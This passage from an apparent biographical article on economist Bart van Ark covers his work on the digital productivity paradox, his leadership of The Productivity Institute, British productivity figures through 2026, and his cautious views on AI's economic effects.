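| Share of the slowdown in the most ICT-intensive industries | 60% | 66% | 54% |

If these industries produced about half of British output, their 54% share of the slowdown is hardly more than one would expect. The American evidence is stronger. There, the same industries, which had bought the most technology, were gaining less from it than before, and their share of all productivity growth fell from 46% to 26%.

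Van Ark explained the paradox by arguing that digital technology was still in its "installation phase". The term comes from the economist Carlota Perez, who divides technological revolutions into a period when firms buy and experiment and a later "deployment phase" when the benefits spread. During installation, a company pays for new systems while still running the old ones, and its managers have to divide their time between them. Weak firms can also survive, particularly when credit and labour are cheap. In the deployment phase, weak firms lose out to better ones, and workers and capital move to where they produce more.

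He cited a survey of more than 550 companies to show how early it was. *Information Technology* (2017), a post on the economist Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist, quotes the survey at length. In 2015, only 28% of North American companies and 16% of European ones were using "big data" analysis in their regular business. About a quarter in each region were running a pilot, and roughly half had not started.

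Installation also involves investment in intangible capital, such as training workers to use a new computer system. National accounts leave out much of this investment. In 2009 van Ark, Janet Hao, Carol Corrado and Charles Hulten studied how intangible capital contributed to European growth. The 2016 paper found that firms were still increasing their spending on it, which fits the idea that they were preparing for gains they had not yet made.

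### Had statisticians missed the gains?

Van Ark partly accepted a simpler explanation, that the gains existed but the statistics missed them. The Conference Board's *Digitized, Not Monetized* (2016) summarises the findings of a longer report he wrote on the subject with Abdul Erumban, Corrado and Gad Levanon. The relative price of ICT equipment and software was falling by almost 10% a year, and that of some ICT services by as much as 30%. Official statistics missed part of this decline, and so understated American business productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year.

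Cloud computing makes firms' use of digital technology harder to measure. A company that buys a server makes an investment, but one that rents the same capacity buys a service, and its capital stock does not grow. By 2016 American firms were spending two-thirds as much on ICT services as on equipment and software, while German and British firms were spending more on services than on equipment and software. Anyone looking only at investment would have thought that firms were losing interest in the technology.

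Even so, 0.3 points is only a quarter of the fall in American growth, and statisticians were already missing some of the decline in computer prices before 2007. Syverson (2016) tested the mismeasurement explanation in four ways and found evidence against it each time. For example, productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, but the slowdown was no larger in those that made or used more ICT. It should have been larger there if uncounted digital output were the cause. Van Ark was right to treat mismeasurement as a minor cause of the slowdown.

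### Late or simply weaker?

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University had a bleaker explanation. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, published the same year, he argued that electricity, the combustion engine and running water had changed almost every part of life, while computers had mainly changed communication, entertainment and office work. He thought computers had given productivity one large boost, from the mid-1990s to about 2004, and that nobody should expect another of that size. The journal issue containing van Ark's paper also included Daniel Sichel's review of Gordon's book and a reply from Gordon.

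The American record fits Gordon's dates well. Byrne and Sichel (2017), in *The productivity slowdown is even more puzzling than you think*, put growth in business output per hour at more than 3% a year in the decade before 2004, about 2% from 2004 to 2010 and near 0.5% from 2010 to 2016. However, Byrne and Corrado (2017) used better price data and estimated that ICT could, over time, add 1.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, much more than economists generally thought. The measured figures were far lower than this potential contribution.

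Both views predicted slow growth in the 2010s, so only a later acceleration could distinguish between them. Van Ark gave no date for one, but wrote that he did not expect large effects on the whole economy "any time soon".

He soon began to look for signs of it. In their 2018 article, he, de Vries and Jäger suggested that European productivity growth might have partly recovered, and projected that it would hold up that year. Instead, growth in output per hour fell from 1.3% in 2017 to 0.7% in 2018 in the European Union, and from 0.9% to zero in Germany, according to Total Economy Database figures in van Ark, de Vries and Erumban's *Productivity & Innovation Competencies in the Midst of the Digital Transformation Age* (2019).

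That paper still raised the possibility of a "tipping point". It treated artificial intelligence and robotics as a continuation of the ICT era, because both depend on the same growth in computing power. It then separated industries that make digital products from those that use them heavily, using a classification based on ICT spending, robots, specialist staff and online sales.

Between 2013 and 2017, American output per hour grew by only 0.6% a year. Digital producers made up 8.2% of the economy but accounted for 86% of that growth. In the European Union, output per hour grew by 0.9% a year. Digital producers there contributed only 0.15 percentage points, but the industries that used digital technology most contributed four times as much as their American counterparts.

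Van Ark and his co-authors borrowed the economist Arnold Harberger's contrast between growth that springs up in a few places, like mushrooms, and growth that rises everywhere, like dough with yeast. In the American figures, growth was concentrated in a few places, which is hard to reconcile with a technology entering wide use and supports Gordon's argument. The European figures are more encouraging, but Europe was recovering from a long slump in those years, and productivity usually rises in a recovery whatever the technology. Van Ark and his co-authors acknowledged this and called their evidence "still thin".

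In *How Not to Miss a Productivity Revival Once Again*, van Ark, de Vries and Erumban (2021) now expected the gains to come during the recovery from COVID-19, and thought the potential gains were larger than at any time in the previous fifteen years. In 2023 The Productivity Institute, which van Ark had gone on to lead, was still asking the question of 2016 in *Why isn't digitalisation improving productivity growth*. The installation theory had explained the slowdown better than it had predicted when the slowdown would end, but the delay does not refute it, since electric motors took decades to transform factories.

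## Leading The Productivity Institute, 2020–2026: British productivity, policy advice and AI

In September 2020 van Ark moved to Manchester to become the first managing director of The Productivity Institute (TPI). The digital paradox he had described in 2016 was most severe in Britain, where output per hour had almost stopped growing after the financial crisis. In an interview with the University of Manchester, he called the country "ground zero" for the productivity puzzle.

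### Britain's missing growth

Benito and Young (2025) estimate in *The UK productivity shortfall in an era of rising labour supply* that British labour productivity was about 20% below its earlier trend just before the pandemic. They attribute about four of the 20 points to rapid growth in the number of workers, mainly through immigration. When employment rises faster than firms can add machinery and buildings, each worker has less capital and produces less. This effect fades as investment catches up, but other causes account for most of the shortfall.

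More recent figures depend on how workers are counted. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) long relied on the Labour Force Survey, a household survey. Over the six quarters to early 2026, that survey showed the number of employees rising by 377,000, while employers' payroll tax records showed it falling by 133,000. Hunsaker and Pittaway (2026) used the tax records in *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook* and found that output per hour grew by 1.1% a year in the two years to mid-2026, after falling by 0.7% a year in the two years before. The survey implied a small fall instead. In June 2026 the ONS advised users to focus on the tax-based series.

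In *The boom in the denominator*, published by The Productivity Institute on 28 August 2026, van Ark's successor Jun Du accepted the tax-based figures but doubted that British firms had become better at what they do. The table shows why. Its hours figure for 2016–2019 is the difference between the other two.

| Growth, % a year | 2016–2019 | Two years to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.0 | 1.3 |
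| Hours worked | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Output per hour | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Output grew more slowly than before the pandemic, and productivity growth was higher only because growth in hours worked had slowed even more. Du argued that this was not an improvement in capability.

A productivity recovery can be real even if hours grow more slowly, since a firm that makes the same goods with fewer people is more productive. But the average also rises when low-productivity jobs disappear, even if no firm improves. The Resolution Foundation's *Forget the hype and gloom* gives evidence against that explanation, finding that the gains appeared throughout the economy and that neither an AI boom nor a slump in retail and hospitality accounts for them. Aubrey (2026), in *From data to knowledge*, likewise found that the private sector produced more than half of productivity growth in the year to early 2026, and that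 very few industries held it back.

But the mechanism Benito and Young describe also works in reverse. When employment stops growing, capital per worker can rise for a while and lift productivity. Two years of data are too few to distinguish this effect from a lasting improvement. Even if the recovery is real, 1.1% a year is about half the rate before 2008, so Britain is still falling further below its old trend.

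### A national institute

TPI began with £26 million from the Economic and Social Research Council, a public research funder, and £6 million from nine academic institutions, according to the University of Groningen. The nine included Manchester, Cambridge and King's College London. The plan covered five years and eight research themes, from investment in people, organisations and knowledge to institutions and governance. Van Ark thought economists dominated the productivity debate too much and wanted them to work with engineers, geographers, political scientists and management scholars.

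He also planned eight regional Productivity Forums and a National Productivity Council to advise policymakers. The forums bring researchers together with local businesses and officials. For national advice, TPI now has an independent Productivity Commission at the NIESR, where van Ark worked in the late 1980s. The first projects concerned the pandemic: how productive people were when working from home, how technology affected health care, and whether green investment could revive the economy.

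By 2025 TPI had ten partner institutions, seven research programmes and nine forums, including one for the South West that opened that July. Mary O'Mahony, van Ark's partner on EU KLEMS, was research director. TPI had set up a Policy Unit in October 2024 to write shorter pieces for government, and it had commissioned 17 papers on productivity policies around the world. It also publishes the *International Productivity Monitor* jointly with Canada's Centre for the Study of Living Standards. It planned reports from all seven programmes for the third National Productivity Week, in spring 2026.

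Van Ark taught a course for executives in which each participant left with one project to try. In The Productivity Institute's *Annual Review 2024/2025* (2025), he wrote that companies seldom use productivity to measure the performance of the whole organisation, and that improving it mostly means connecting things they already do. TPI also helped to test a two-week mobile app course on strategy for small firms. Of those who started, 80% finished, and many more than before intended to act on what they had learned. The pilot did not establish whether their firms became more productive.

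TPI's influence on government is also hard to judge. The review mentions many meetings with ministers and officials. In its most specific example, the MP Andy MacNae used research from the North West forum to help influence the June 2025 spending review. This is TPI's own account, and it does not identify a decision that changed as a result.

### Underinvestment and fragmented policy

When he arrived, van Ark already thought British productivity had two main problems. In the Manchester interview he said that Britain had chronically underinvested in human, organisational and knowledge capital, and that policy was fragmented at every level of government, so the investments it did make yielded less than they could. He admired how quickly Americans could expand a successful activity and how German governments coordinate policy between levels and regions.

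*The Productivity Agenda*, which van Ark edited with Diane Coyle and Jim Pendrill in 2023, added a third problem, the slow spread of knowledge. In a talk at the Royal Society of Edinburgh, summarised in The Productivity Institute's *How not to miss the productivity revival again*, he said that Britain has excellent companies but too little of what they know reaches smaller firms and other regions.

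TPI's research on investment supports the first part of the diagnosis but suggests that money is only part of the remedy. Researchers found that British firms invest less in buildings and machinery when capital costs more, but that financing costs affect intangible investment less. They also found that cautious managers reduce investment by demanding high returns before approving a project, which cheaper finance would do little to change.

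Du later wrote in *Look inside, look around, look beyond* (2026) that researchers know much more about inputs and outcomes than about what connects them, and cannot explain why similar firms get such different results from the same technology, skills and investment. Bloom and colleagues had found part of the explanation in management. If these differences in results are large, the return on extra investment depends heavily on which firms make it.

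To deal with fragmentation, van Ark and Anna Valero of the London School of Economics wrote a blueprint for a new national institution for growth and productivity. The blueprint appeared in November 2023 and formed a chapter of the *Agenda*. In July 2025 TPI and the NIESR published *Joining Up Pro-Productivity Policies in the UK*, a collection van Ark co-edited. It called for a Growth and Productivity Commission created by Act of Parliament, which a new government could not quietly close. It also called for a Prime Minister's Department, a delivery unit that works across ministries, fiscal rules that favour long-term investment, and more power for regional authorities.

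These proposals would add three central bodies to a system that, in van Ark's view, already has too many organisations with a stake in productivity. They make sense only if the new bodies can overrule or replace some of the old ones. Devolution carries a similar risk, and Aubrey asks whether it will shrink the public sector or enlarge it by duplicating work.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 took up parts of this agenda. It adopted an industrial strategy, on which TPI submitted advice, and set up a new body for skills. But it had still not created a statutory commission by July 2025, when TPI repeated the call for one.

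Van Ark has reservations about industrial policy too. In June 2025 he and Andy Westwood, TPI's policy director, published a commentary on the British strategy titled "taking a punt?". His Dutch commentary *Rapport Wennink kent blinde vlekken die effectiviteit kunnen ondermijnen*, published in ESB that December, supported the investment plan in the Wennink report but criticised its emphasis on established companies, its focus on engineering and its optimism about industrial policy. Similarly, in TPI's 2025 review, he and his fellow managers blamed older, less dynamic firms for weakening competition and innovation in Britain.

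*Productivity trends and policies in the Netherlands* (Van der Plaat, Sommer and Bettendorf, 2025) applies van Ark's classification of productivity policies to Dutch policy.

### Public services and Baumol's cost disease

Van Ark wrote two chapters on public services, one in the *Agenda* with Joel Hoskin and Nina Jörden and one alone in the 2025 collection. Both concern Baumol's cost disease, named after the American economist William Baumol. If factory workers come to produce twice as much an hour and their wages double, a nurse who sees as many patients as before must also earn more, or she will leave for a better-paid job. The cost of treating each patient then rises, although the hospital is no less efficient, and taxpayers must spend more to keep the same service.

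Recent British figures are similar. Aubrey calculates that between early 2019 and early 2026, productivity within the private sector rose by 6.8%, while in the public sector it fell slightly and relative prices rose. Its share of the workforce grew from 23.8% to 26.8%. Yet Aubrey doubts that cost disease explains this, because industries with high value added were shedding workers and the state was absorbing them. Brexit and the pandemic had also given the state more to do.

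The objection is only partly convincing. Baumol's argument implies that workers move towards services whose productivity does not grow, provided people keep wanting those services. But if the state expanded because it took on new tasks, part of the extra cost comes from political decisions, not Baumol's cost disease, and better-run hospitals would not remove it. Output per hour alone does not measure whether patients recover sooner, and in Edinburgh van Ark argued for judging productivity, particularly in the public sector, by how well resources produce better outcomes.

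### AI: patience without a guarantee

Van Ark has discussed AI mostly as the latest digital technology that has yet to raise measured productivity. In their 2021 article, he and his colleagues still attributed the slow gains from digital technology mainly to time lags. They also found that workers' innovation skills had increased mostly in industries with faster productivity growth, but could not tell which had caused which. In *Will the Fourth Industrial Revolution deliver as promised?*, a 2022 essay for the Global Innovation Index, van Ark and Fleming compared the digital age with earlier industrial revolutions, when inventions also spread widely as their costs fell.

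He went into more detail in June 2023, when he hosted *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity*, an episode of The Productivity Institute's podcast *Productivity Puzzles*. He said AI would affect most occupations, but "potential is not the same as realisation". He stressed that AI depends on other technologies, such as software, hardware and data collection. He read out forecasts of how much AI might add to annual productivity growth. Goldman Sachs expected about 1.5 percentage points, with a range of 0.3 to 2.9, which he took as a sign of how uncertain such estimates are. McKinsey expected 0.1 to 0.6 points from generative AI alone.

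His guests sounded more confident. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University described a study in which call-centre workers with an AI assistant became 14% more productive on average, and the least experienced about 35%. Tera Allas of McKinsey explained why such gains are smaller in the national figures. A programmer who codes twice as fast but spends only a third of the day coding saves a sixth of her time and gets about 20% more done. Allas estimated that roughly a third of all jobs offered no real scope for automation with AI.

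In spring 2024 van Ark, de Vries and Erumban published *Are Intangibles Running out of Steam?* in the *International Productivity Monitor*. Van Ark had still found intangible investment rising in 2016. If it falters, waiting longer will not bring the productivity gains from AI.

That May he gave the Schumpeter Lecture at WIFO, an Austrian economic research institute. According to WIFO (2024), he recommended more patience over the effects of AI and robotics but did not guarantee that productivity growth would recover, which would also require the right economic, political and social conditions.

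In his Edinburgh talk, given sometime between the *Agenda* and the opening of the ninth forum, he was more specific. Many people had tried ChatGPT, he said, but few companies used AI systematically. Doing so would require an educated workforce, sound software, good data and more computing power, including advances such as quantum computing. He seems to have been mistaken about quantum computing, since AI has spread a long way without it. According to official figures for June 2026 reported by The Next Web (2026), the share of British businesses using AI had almost tripled since late 2023, although the gap between digitally advanced industries and the rest was, if anything, widening.

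On 4 December 2024, at the Economic and Social Research Institute in Dublin, van Ark asked whether the world was reliving the paradox that the economist Robert Solow described in 1987, when computers were widespread but their effect did not show up in the productivity statistics. His slides, van Ark (2024), *Are Pro-Productivity Policies Fit for Purpose?*, listed "the ugly sides of technology", ageing, climate change and deglobalisation as reasons why this time might be different. In TPI's 2025 review he was more optimistic about individual businesses, saying they could use AI to predict patterns and deal with problems before they arose.

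In 2026 van Ark mainly put questions to others. In April he interviewed Diane Coyle for The Productivity Institute's *Ask the expert on… what is productivity?*, where she explained why ordinary statistics capture the effects of AI poorly. In July he hosted Coyle and Martin Baily of the Brookings Institution for the institute's *The Productivity Impetus from Generative AI*. They discussed *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026). The article distinguishes innovations that speed up growth only until everyone has adopted them from two kinds with long-lasting effects on productivity growth: general-purpose technologies and inventions that improve research itself.

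*Productiviteitswinst door AI op microniveau levert nog geen macrowonder op* (Inklaar, 2026) cites a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% of those had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. They still expected a productivity gain of 1.4%. This result, like the slow growth of the 2010s, is consistent with both van Ark's argument about lags and the view that the technology's effect is small.

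Van Ark has made no statement on AI safety or alignment that can be found.

### Handing over

Jun Du succeeded van Ark on 1 August 2026, as Alliance Manchester Business School announced in *The Productivity Institute appoints Professor Jun Du as new Managing Director*. She came from Aston University, where she had founded the Centre for Business Prosperity. She is an expert on British trade and the Chinese economy. Fiona Devine, a dean at the University of Manchester, credited van Ark with "a pivotal role" in establishing TPI. Du has since changed TPI's central question from why Britain fell behind to whether it can adapt fast enough. She also has to secure TPI's future, because its main grant ends in March 2027.

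Van Ark remains at TPI as a senior fellow and at Alliance Manchester Business School as professor of productivity studies. Groningen made him an honorary professor in 2020 and still lists him as one. After he left The Conference Board, it retained him as a senior advisor, according to the biographical note accompanying his *We May be Missing the Productivity Revival in the Global Economy*. His earlier fellowships include one at the McKinsey Global Institute in 1992–93, and he wrote his 2019 paper on digital transformation for a European Commission fellowship programme. His 2024 curriculum vitae lists no prizes.
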